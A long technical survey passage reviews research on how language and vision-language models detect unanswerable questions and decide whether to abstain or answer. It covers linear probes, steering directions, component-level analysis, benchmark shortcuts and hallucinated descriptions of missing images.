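In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions about a supplied text that sometimes lacked the answer. They scored abstentions with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of abstentions that were right) on a scale of 0 to 100. With an ordinary prompt, Flan-T5, the smallest model, scored 37 on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 and 6 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They then trained linear probes on 800 examples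 to predict answerability from the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token. With the same prompt, the probes scored 76 to 90.

Given the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in each test set, a classifier that called every question unanswerable would get an F1 of 67 on SQuAD, 82 on Natural Questions and 57 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The probes scored only slightly higher on Natural Questions, at 86 to 87, which is weak evidence that the models had information about answerability that their responses didn't reflect. The probes' scores of 83 to 90 on SQuAD and 76 to 78 on MuSiQue are better evidence.

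A hint in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised Flan-T5's own scores to 92 on SQuAD and 86 on Natural Questions, while the probe's scores hardly changed. The hint seems to have changed how the model used its information without adding to it. But the signal of unanswerability may also have been weaker when the models wrongly gave an answer. In Slobodkin and colleagues' plots of the hidden states, the unanswerable questions that the models answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones they declined.

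A probe can also find information that a model never uses, so the researchers erased the answerability information from the last layer of Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, as it began its response to SQuAD questions. Its F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model relied on that information or on something erased with it. The share of answerable questions it answered with an exact match to the reference also fell, from 87% to 82%.

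### One signal or several

If answerability were a single property in the hidden states, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on another. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found that their method transferred fairly well between four sets of questions about supplied passages. For each layer and several token positions, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They kept the vector that, when added to the hidden state, most raised the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". In both models they tested, this vector came from near the middle of the network.

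On the dataset it came from, this vector recognised 82% to 84% of unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than a trained classifier. On unseen datasets its recall fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for the classifier. These recall figures exaggerate the vector's advantage, since a low threshold can keep recall high while causing more false abstentions. The vector's F1 score was 1.8 to 11.9 points higher than the classifier's on three datasets but 8.4 to 12.2 points lower on MuSiQue. The best threshold also varied between datasets, so a developer would have to set it again for new material.

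Transfer was much less reliable when the questions differed more. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes for Gemma 2 on SQuAD and tested them on four other kinds of question. One gave the values of n and u and asked for n × t. Another asked for the age of an actor, either a real one such as Gerard Butler or an unknown "Tania Scott". A linear probe was about 90% accurate on SQuAD and did well on the equations but badly on the actors. The best single autoencoder features reached about 80% on SQuAD and transferred just as unevenly. Other features worked well for the equations and the actors, but searching on SQuAD did not find them.

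Itai and colleagues compared the reasons for abstaining more directly in Qwen3-4B. They computed one direction each for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety refusals, using 64 pairs of prompts that differed only in the phrase that should cause an abstention. The three directions overlapped only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety.

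That shared part affected the model's responses. The model at first expressed uncertainty when asked who played Susie Trenton, a nonexistent character, in the film *When We First Met*. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it named "Emily Lacey", an invented actress. Steering worked best in the middle layers, as it did for Lavi and colleagues and in the confidence experiment on Gemma 3 27B. But Itai and colleagues built and tested their directions with the same kind of matched prompts, so their results don't show how well the directions transfer to other questions.

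### Splitting the margin into contributions

A direction in the middle layers can change the decision, but finding one does not identify the components that carry the decision out. Nguyen and colleagues looked for those components by splitting up the commit-abstain margin. This margin is the highest logit among tokens that open an answer minus the highest among tokens that open an abstention. They counted 17 tokens as opening an abstention, including "I", "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and every other token as opening an answer.

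The margin can be split because of how a transformer builds its final hidden state. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to the hidden state, so the final state is a sum. A token's logit measures how well the final state matches that token's own vector. The margin is therefore

margin = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K, where v_k = (u_c − u_a) · c_k

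Here c_k is the output of component k, u_c is the vector of the best answering token, u_a is the vector of the best abstaining token, and κ collects a few constant terms. A positive v_k pushes towards commitment and a negative one towards abstention. The split requires holding the final rescaling of the hidden state fixed, which is an approximation.

In one example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset treats this as an open research question, but the model replied that they could. The margin was +7.94, and the MLP in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. Without that direct contribution, the margin would have been −0.33, which favours abstaining. The largest opposing contributions were −2.73 from the MLP in layer 27, the last to contribute, and −2.29 from the MLP in layer 21.

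In another example, a passage reported that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asked whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's had not. The 20 contributions that Nguyen and colleagues list for this case add up to −5.22, but the margin was +1.37, so everything else in the network must have added 6.59. They count both this reply and the one about multiple sclerosis as unsupported commitments. That is doubtful, because the multiple sclerosis reply is fairly safe and the Labour reply corrects the question's false premise.

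### Finding the components that matter

To find which heads and MLPs affect the decision, Nguyen and colleagues used a method called causal gating:

1. Give each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and leave the model's weights unchanged.
2. Adjust all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. From that starting point, add pressure to open every gate. Label a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed.
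4. Return to the same starting point and add pressure to close every gate. Label a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open.

The procedure excludes components that follow the pressure both times. The researchers ran it from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it received the same label in at least eight runs.

They applied this to ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets: SQuAD, MuSiQue and KUQ, a set of questions that includes unsolved problems and future events. The remaining components made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. The share was small partly because the researchers first narrowed each model to between 72 and 87 candidates. But quadrupling the number of candidates for three models added at most two components of each type. The selected components reproduced the sign of the full margin in 88% of cases.

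### When commitment builds up

When Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions layer by layer, the total rose towards answering through the first 80% of the network, even for questions on which the model eventually abstained. For those questions, the later layers then pushed strongly towards abstention. For unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept rising until 90% of the way through the network, and the correction after that was too small to make the model abstain.

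This is good evidence that the last fifth of the network usually settles the opening word, but not that the decision originates there. The split counts only what a component adds directly to the final logits, so if a middle layer detects a missing fact and later layers act on that information, the split attributes the effect to the later layers. That would explain why steering experiments work best in the middle layers even though the corrections appear late.

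The push towards abstention was too small in some cases and too strong in others. On average, the margin favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 29% of the answerable ones. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B's push towards abstention was too strong, with the margin on the wrong side for 74% of answerable questions and 1.6% of unanswerable ones. The models did not share a tilt towards answering, and moving their thresholds would mostly have replaced one kind of error with the other.

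### Why removing "commitment" components produces more answers

Nguyen and colleagues found that removing a model's commitment-promoting components made it abstain less, the opposite of what their label suggests. On average, removal turned abstentions into answers on 31.7% of test questions and answers into abstentions on only 3.4%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 60.0% and zero. Removal also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, while removing the same number of random components lowered it by only 0.07.

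The proposed explanation is that these components keep answerable and unanswerable questions apart, so removing them collapses that separation. This explains the drop in AUROC but not the direction of the changes, since a collapse could make the model abstain on every question.

The labelling rule explains this better. It depends on the difference between a component's average contribution to the margin on answerable questions and its average contribution on unanswerable ones, regardless of whether the component raises or lowers the margin. The figures in the third row below come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the others are invented.

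| What the component does | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes to answer answerable questions | +2 | 0 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |
| Pushes to abstain on unanswerable questions | 0 | −2 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |
| Pushes to answer, mostly on unanswerable questions | +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| Pushes to abstain on answerable questions | −2 | 0 | −2 | Abstention-promoting |

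The component in the second row does what a good abstention mechanism should, but it has the commitment label. In the experiment, removing it turned correct abstentions into answers and made the two kinds of question harder to tell apart.

This can't be the full explanation, because strengthening the components had the effects their labels describe. Multiplying the outputs of the commitment-promoting components by up to 3 cut false abstention from 32.0% to 21.0% and raised unsupported commitment from 29.6% to 41.8%. Strengthening the abstention-promoting components had the reverse effect. If the commitment-promoting group contained only detectors like the one in the second row, strengthening it would have reduced unsupported commitment. The group therefore probably contains both components that push the model towards answering and components that help it abstain.

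Across ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components turned abstentions into answers on an average of 17.1% of questions and answers into abstentions on 7.8%. This is the expected direction if the components promote abstention, but Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini account for the whole difference. Across the other eight models, the averages are 9.2% and 9.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs by 10 to 1,000. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated false abstention in most models, but strengthening the abstention-promoting ones never eliminated unsupported commitment. They conclude that abstention components cannot guarantee an abstention by themselves. However, the moderate changes are more reliable evidence. At the higher strengths, a component's output far outweighs everything else in the hidden state, and a model producing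 nonsense would usually be counted as committing, because every token outside the list of 17 counts as a commitment.

### A classifier that reads the components

The selected components contain information that helps predict answerability, whatever the labels mean. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this prediction from 16 to 64 of the contributions and a few summary statistics. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of the margin's sign, averaged over the ten models.

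| Dataset | Sign of the margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 70.4% | 77.4% |
| Average | 69.2% | 81.4% |

The same kind of classifier trained on randomly chosen components averaged only 69.4%, so the selection mattered. An existing detector that reads complete hidden states averaged 79.2%, which suggests that much of the information is also available elsewhere in the network. Even a linear classifier on the selected components gained 10.6 points over the sign of the margin, compared with 12.2 for the neural network. The neural network also transferred to two unseen datasets, gaining 6.9 points on average.

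Most of the improvement came from a drop in false abstentions, from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging from the accuracy figures, unsupported commitment, the problem under study, fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. A developer could trade some of one gain for the other by choosing a stricter threshold.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* describes a way to intervene while a reasoning model is still working on a question. After each segment of reasoning, a linear probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system inserts an instruction that encourages the model to abstain.

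The gain on KUQ is nearly three times that on either of the other datasets, but a classifier could do well on KUQ partly by recognising a style of question. Questions about unsolved problems and future events may be recognisable from their wording, and none of the methods in the comparison used the wording alone.

### What the question's wording already gives away

Kazei included this check in a study of three small models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B. For each property, the study compared a linear probe on the hidden state before the first token with four classifiers that had no access to the model. One classifier used the words of the question, and the others used features such as its length and any year it mentioned, in some cases with its subject area and expected difficulty. The probe counts as evidence about the model only if it outperforms the best of these classifiers.

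| What to predict in Qwen3-1.7B | Best classifier without hidden states | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it will decline or answer wrongly | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| The same, for recent events only | 77.4% | 87.0% |
| Whether it will answer correctly | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| The same, for obscure older facts only | 83.0% | 80.5% |

The hidden state therefore helped predict whether the model was about to decline, but added almost nothing to predictions of whether its answer would be right. Without the comparison, 82.4% accuracy at predicting correct answers would have looked like self-knowledge. The probe's advantage at predicting a decline was larger in Gemma 2 2B, at 16.3 points, but in Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

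The result for correct answers doesn't hold for every model. On the trivia datasets PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe beat the best text classifier by 24.9 and 21.3 points in Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4.4 and 9.6 points in Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't seem to be the reason, since the probe's advantage on PopQA was 5.8 points in Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests the cause may be the same training that taught Llama to decline.

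### Forcing the opening words

Kazei then tested whether the direction found by the probe controls abstention. Just before Qwen3-1.7B wrote its first token, Kazei added a multiple of that direction to the last layer's hidden state once. The table shows the effect on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, and gives the size of the added vector relative to the hidden state's average length. For the last two rows, Kazei left the hidden state unchanged and supplied the first word instead.

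| Intervention | Response opens like an abstention | Response is an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| Push of 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| Push of 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| Push of 1.8 | 100% | 30% |
| First word "As" | supplied | 37% |
| First word "No" | supplied | 27% |

The model's abstentions usually begin with "As", but its answers can too. When asked who directed *Emilia Pérez*, the model originally named Luis Llosa. After a push of 0.9, it began with "As of 2024" but still gave a wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez. The director was Jacques Audiard.

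Pushing hard enough always produced the opening, but only about a third of the responses became abstentions, roughly as many as when Kazei supplied the word. With 30 questions per condition, the differences between 27%, 30% and 37% are too small to interpret. The direction in the last layer therefore seems to control little more than the choice of first word. Two other directions had the same effect. One was the autoencoder feature for "As", and the other came from directly maximising the probability of an abstention opening. These two directions and the probe's were 50 to 81 degrees from one another.

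A push of 1.2 in the opposite direction preserved only 17% of the model's abstentions and turned 77% into wrong answers, so suppressing abstention did not reveal hidden knowledge. The same push left 93% of the originally correct answers correct, so the direction affected whether the model attempted an answer much more than its ability to answer correctly.

Gemma 2 2B abstained more often when pushed. A very strong push turned 87% of its wrong answers into abstentions, and pushes no longer than the hidden state turned 30% to 40%. Pushes of the same moderate sizes in random directions produced abstentions in 3% to 20% of cases, so the direction mattered, though disturbing the model in any direction had some effect.

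The first token can predict the decision very well without causing it, so these results are compatible with the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that the first token almost always predicts the type of response. Those researchers observed openings the models chose themselves. A natural "Unfortunately" usually reflects a state that also favours abstaining at the next token, whereas a forced "As" leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

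### Is the default to decline or to answer?

In the studies of Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models decline to answer unless a familiar name suppresses that default. Nguyen and colleagues describe a push towards answering that later components may correct. Kazei describes Qwen3-1.7B as answering by default, based partly on a failed search for an autoencoder feature that marks false answers. The strongest features for those answers reflected topic and phrasing, so a false answer may be an ordinary attempt to answer by a model that lacks the fact.

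These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the margin alone can't distinguish them. If declining is the default, a constant push to decline opposes the push towards an answer, and familiarity reduces the push to decline. If answering is the default, only a doubt signal opposes the push towards an answer.

Declining by default: margin = A − (D − F)

Answering by default: margin = A − W

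Suppose A is 3 and D is 5. A familiar name with F = 4 gives a margin of 3 − 5 + 4 = 2, and an unfamiliar one with F = 0 gives 3 − 5 + 0 = −2. A model with no default to decline would produce the same margins if W were 1 for the familiar name and 5 for the unfamiliar one, since 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 − 5 = −2. The order of the layers doesn't distinguish the two models either. If familiarity cancels the default in the middle layers, the later layers will push towards abstention only when the name is unfamiliar, which is also the pattern a late correction would produce.

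Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences between models. Llama 3.2 3B declined nearly all of the recent questions it couldn't answer, Gemma 2 2B declined fewer, and Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third. If later training sets the default, a single account need not fit every model.

The questions differed too. A model may or may not recognize a name, but to tell that a passage omits a fact, it has to compare the question with the text. Even in the same model, familiarity could control abstention for names while a doubt signal controls it for passages. Heindrich and colleagues found uneven transfer between reading questions and questions about actors, which fits this possibility.

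The studies also used different measures. The work on names followed features from the name's position through the network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted direct contributions to the first token of the response. Their list of abstention openings also leaves out "As", so their margin would count most of Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions as commitments. Even if the list suits the ten models they tested, it could make a comparison with Kazei misleading.

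### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this directly by removing both signals and observing what the model does. They could start with matched pairs like those Itai and colleagues built, covering unfamiliar names, passages with a missing fact and questions that omit a necessary detail. They would use half of the pairs to find one direction for familiarity and another for doubt about the question. On the other half, they would set each signal to a neutral value, such as its average over ordinary text, first separately and then together.

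| Signals set to neutral | If declining is the default | If answering is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, on questions the model answers | Abstains more | Still answers |
| Doubt, on questions the model declines | Still declines | Answers more |
| Both | Declines | Answers |

The changes would have to stay within the signals' normal range and cover all layers, because Che and Li found that single features had little effect at normal values and that changing one layer left much of the behaviour in place. The researchers would also need to compare against random directions and judge complete responses, because an opening such as "As of 2024" can still lead to an answer.

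Running the test on one model before and after it was trained to abstain would show whether training sets the default. If the result changed between those versions, the disagreement between the Haiku and Qwen3-1.7B results would be mostly due to training. If it changed between names and passages within one version, the two accounts would be of different mechanisms in the same network. The hardest part would be choosing the neutral value, because the average familiarity of names in ordinary text may already be high enough to suppress a default of declining to answer.

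## When the missing evidence is in an image

Most vision-language models join a language model to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numerical features. In the standard design, as described in *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), the encoder computes features for small patches of the image, and a learned projection converts them into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. These vectors, called image tokens, usually go before the question, and the language model processes everything as one sequence.

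The language model has learned from text which answers usually follow which questions, so it can often produce a plausible answer without using the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how weakly training discourages this. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The second model's average training loss is higher by

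I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A when only the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty when the image V is known too. A model gains less from using the image when the answer is easier to predict from the question alone. Suppose that 90% of the fire engines in the training images are red and 10% are yellow, and that the image always shows which. For questions about their colour, ignoring the image adds −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33, to the average loss. If four colours were equally common, it would add ln 4, or about 1.39.

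Ordinary training data also pair each question with the right image, so the loss never depends on what the model does when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues propose that in those cases the model answers as if it had filled in the images that usually accompany such a question. Unlike the calculation, this is an assumption about how trained models behave.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

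Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without providing any image. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described nonexistent details without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added instructions common in evaluations, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

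They call this behaviour a mirage. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' observation that images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy.

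Asadi and colleagues also ran six benchmarks without their images, and four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. That figure includes answers that random guessing would get right. The last column below removes them for GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks with published counts.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Random guessing | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept above guessing |
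|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |

Without the images, the model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing. The questions contain many cues. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a chest X-ray benchmark's training questions, beat the leading multimodal models on the benchmark's held-out test and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, though it had the advantage of training on that style of question.

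To remove such cues, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. This filter is too aggressive, because three models guessing independently would remove 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions with the images, below random guessing, because the filter had selected questions the model tended to get wrong.

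Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess lowered its accuracy on the three benchmarks in the table. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if it had an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that a model may produce a mirage in two ways, either by answering from patterns in the text or by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They trained probes to recognise responses that hardly changed when they took the image away. On matched pairs, linear probes on the hidden states of single responses were 57% to 75% accurate, and one on attention outputs reached 81%. This is some evidence of an internal signal, but they ran the probes on finished responses and left a causal test of the two routes to future work.

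Two of the six benchmarks Asadi and colleagues tested contain questions about videos. On these too, the models' accuracy without the frames was greater than the improvement from adding them. Research on abstention has otherwise focused on still images, and work on audio seems much scarcer.

### Answering a question and judging whether it has an answer

A missing image is an extreme case, and more often the image is there but lacks a detail needed to answer the question, such as the lettering on a distant sign. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces VAD-R, a benchmark of such cases built from unedited photographs. In the unanswerable questions, the relevant detail is usually too small to make out or hidden behind something. The test set has 300 questions, half of them unanswerable.

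He and Chen first gave each model only the image and the question. In a separate run, they asked it whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, and allowed only "yes" or "no". The table shows how often the models abstained in the first run and answered "no" in the second.

| Model | Unanswerable, direct | Answerable, direct | Unanswerable, yes or no | Answerable, yes or no |
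|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 0% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 2.0% | 94.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 0% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 3.3% | 98.7% | 61.6% |

When asked whether each question could be answered, the models identified most of the unanswerable ones but also rejected many answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected nearly two thirds of the answerable questions, so its 98.7% score overstates how well it tells answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

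One signal with two thresholds could produce results like these. If the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, then based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's yes-or-no results, a threshold that catches 13.3% of the unanswerable questions would reject about 0.7% of the answerable ones. The model rejected none of the answerable questions when it answered directly.

The way He and Chen built VAD-R probably inflates the yes-or-no results. They kept an unanswerable question only if Qwen3.6-27B, shown the image and a proposed explanation, was highly confident that the evidence was insufficient. Only 926 of 4,066 candidates passed, so that model's 96.7% in the table partly reflects this selection. A human check of 100 test questions found the labels and explanations fully correct for 93.

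Hidden states also carried the answerability signal when the model answered directly. As in several text-only studies, He and Chen took the difference between the average hidden states for answerable and unanswerable questions. They computed this direction from the yes-or-no prompts, then applied it to hidden states from direct answering. In layer 31 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the yes-or-no prompts. In the 7B model, the figures at layer 22 were 0.94 and 0.95. The two prompts thus seem to share an answerability direction, which the model hardly uses when it answers directly.

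The wording of the questions can't easily explain this result. A classifier that received the questions without the images was 48% accurate on VAD-R, no better than chance, because He and Chen had filtered out questions whose wording indicated the label. They suggest that ordinary training creates the gap by rewarding substantive responses, but they did not test this.

### Making the model decide first

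Rep2Act, a method by He and Chen, makes the model choose between "answerable" (A) and "unanswerable" (U) before it writes anything else. A small classifier estimates the probability of A from the later hidden states, and the model's logits for the two letters give a second estimate. For the 3B model, the system averages the two estimates and chooses A if the result is at least 50%. For example, if the classifier gives 30% and the logits give 60%, the average is 45%, so the system inserts U and the model explains what evidence is missing.

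During fine-tuning, one part of the loss pushes the two logits apart:

loss = max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U))

Here v_A and v_U are the logits, and s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If v_A is 2.0 and v_U is 1.6 on an unanswerable question, the loss is 1.4. The loss is zero only when v_U exceeds v_A by at least 1. Another part of the loss trains the rest of the response to agree with the chosen letter. Adding this part reduced the share of responses that contradicted the chosen letter from 11% to less than 1%.

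The table shows how often different methods correctly chose between answering and abstaining with the 3B model. It does not measure whether the answers were right.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 56.7% |
| Yes-or-no question, no training | 74.7% |
| Best ordinary fine-tuning on example responses | 77.7% |
| Classifier on the first token's logits, model unchanged | 81.3% |
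| Rep2Act | 86.3% |

Rep2Act scored 29.6 points higher than direct answering, but asking the yes-or-no question alone accounted for 18 of those points. Rep2Act beat the best alternative in the table, a classifier, by 5 points. The classifier began every abstention with a fixed phrase and left the unchanged model to give the reason, which was often wrong.

Most of the gain disappeared on other benchmarks. On UNK-VQA, which alters either the image or the question of ordinary examples, correct decisions rose from 50.6% to 55.4%, while always abstaining would have scored 53.8%. On TUBench, which includes geometry, tables and computer code, they rose from 53.3% to 56.8%. The signal the method learned to use works well on questions about small or hidden details in photographs, but it is not a general way to detect unanswerable questions.

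### Shortcuts in image benchmarks

A benchmark can exaggerate a model's ability to abstain if the question or image alone reveals that there is no answer. He and Chen looked for such shortcuts by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question or only the image, then using classifiers to predict from its hidden states whether the question was answerable. On MM-UPD, a widely used test, the classifier was 90.2% accurate when the model was given only the question. It was 99.8% accurate on the part where the benchmark's designers had removed the correct option from a multiple-choice list. On TUBench's table problems, where the designers had blanked out cells, the classifier was 99.7% accurate when the model was given only the image.

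UNK-VQA had no such leak. The classifier without images was 54.0% accurate there, about what it would score by calling every question unanswerable. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, used 10,000 examples from this benchmark to test whether InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, had any useful signal of answerability. They tried its confidence, its hidden states, the match between image and question, and several combinations, but the AUROC never exceeded 0.54.

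Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model's reliance on the relevant part of an image indicates that it has enough evidence to answer. They covered the region that the question concerned and measured how far confidence in the original answer fell. It fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random region of the same size, so the model was using the relevant region. But the size of the fall separated answerable from unanswerable questions no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). For example, if the question is about the text on a blurred T-shirt, covering the shirt may change the model's confidence a great deal even though the text was already unreadable. The procedure failed to find a usable region in 45% of the test examples, which may have hidden a weak effect.

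The contrast with VAD-R could come from the older model or from the benchmark. The model's age probably doesn't fully explain it, since Rep2Act, built on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had an AUROC of only 0.58 on UNK-VQA. That benchmark mixes questions with several plausible answers, confusing questions, missing objects and questions that need outside knowledge, so a single signal may not cover them all.

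### Instructions, fine-tuning and steering on the same questions

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of making InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstain, using the same 900 unanswerable questions. Its refusal rate includes safety refusals, but these made up at most 2.4% of the original models' responses under any prompt, so the rate is close to an abstention rate.

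Telling models to refuse when the image lacks evidence raised their refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. Telling them to refuse requests that "should not be answered", without mentioning evidence, raised it by 18 to 41 points. Telling them to refuse only unsafe requests changed it by −2 to +13 points. Permission to decline therefore seems to matter at least as much as an explanation of when to decline. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered the rate by about 8 points in the InternVL models and raised it by 15 in Qwen.

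Fine-tuning had a larger effect in most cases. The table gives refusal rates with no added instruction.

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

ORPO and SimPO, like direct preference optimisation (DPO), learn from preferred and rejected responses. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred response directly, which may explain why its results are so close to those of supervised fine-tuning. Abstention varies widely under DPO, so knowing only that a model had preference training is little help in predicting how much it will abstain.

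Some of the new refusals also contained an answer. A model might write that the photograph doesn't show a man's age and then estimate that he is 45. Suresh and colleagues gave each response one main label and separately flagged any that combined refusal language with a real attempt to answer. In InternVL3-2B, these mixed responses reached 33.2% after ORPO and 30.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Under the same prompts, they made up at most 5.3% in the original models.

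A mixed response counts as a commitment on the strict reading because the user still receives an unsupported answer. Even if every mixed response were counted as a commitment, InternVL3-2B would have abstained cleanly on at least 50.7% of the questions after ORPO, far more than before. Fine-tuning may have made refusal phrases more likely without reducing the chance of a later answer as much. Kazei's forced openings had a similar result in a text model.

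Suresh and colleagues steered models using the difference in average hidden states between questions a model had refused and questions it had answered. Adding this direction raised refusal by 1 to 15 points, depending on the model and prompt. A random direction and one built from shuffled labels had no comparable effect.

Every question in the main test was unanswerable, so these results don't show how often the changes made models decline questions they could have answered. None of the fine-tuned or steered models refused to describe an image, but a model could pass that check and still decline every question about a small detail.

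In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Telling the model to abstain when evidence was insufficient raised correct abstention on UNK-VQA from 33.2% to 93.8%. But accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%, so the model had almost stopped answering.

The paper's own method steers the model with six features from a sparse autoencoder. It adds three features associated with abstaining and subtracts three associated with answering, and it steers more strongly when the abstention features are already active. Correct abstention rose to 50.3% and accuracy fell to 31.5%. Thresholds on ordinary confidence measures did nearly as well. A threshold on the spread of the model's output probabilities gave 49.8% correct abstention and 29.0% accuracy.

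The best method depended on why the question had no answer. Hasanov and colleagues used MM-UPD's paired questions, where a model scores only if it answers the solvable version and abstains on the unsolvable one. When the question didn't fit the image, steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%, slightly better than any confidence threshold. When the right option was missing from the list, steering reached 30.2%, while a threshold on the answer's probability reached 41.3%. Options that all fit badly may lower a model's confidence even though the image and question belong together. The 99.8% shortcut on missing options weakens that comparison, because a method could benefit from the wording of the list.

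### Absent, damaged and conflicting evidence

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested models on MM-AQA, their benchmark of 2,079 questions about academic diagrams and long documents. They altered about half of the questions to have no reliable answer, varying what was wrong with the evidence. With a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable diagram questions and GPT-5 on 4.9%. A prompt that spelled out consequences for errors raised these rates to 41.7% and 37.2%.

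The published totals imply that, with the stronger prompt, Claude abstained on only about 5% of the answerable diagram questions. Its new abstentions were therefore mostly on unanswerable questions, so the prompt drew on a useful signal. Adding a second model call to check each answer, without the stronger prompt, raised correct abstention to 82.9%. But it also made the system abstain on about half of the answerable questions, so the check mostly made the system more cautious.

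The next table breaks down Claude's correct abstentions by the type of alteration, using the stronger prompt and written reasoning.

| Alteration | Source | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Question refers to something nonexistent or impossible to see | Diagrams | 78.5% |
| Several conflicting interpretations | Diagrams | 45.8% |
| Image blurred, darkened or partly obscured | Diagrams | 43.3% |
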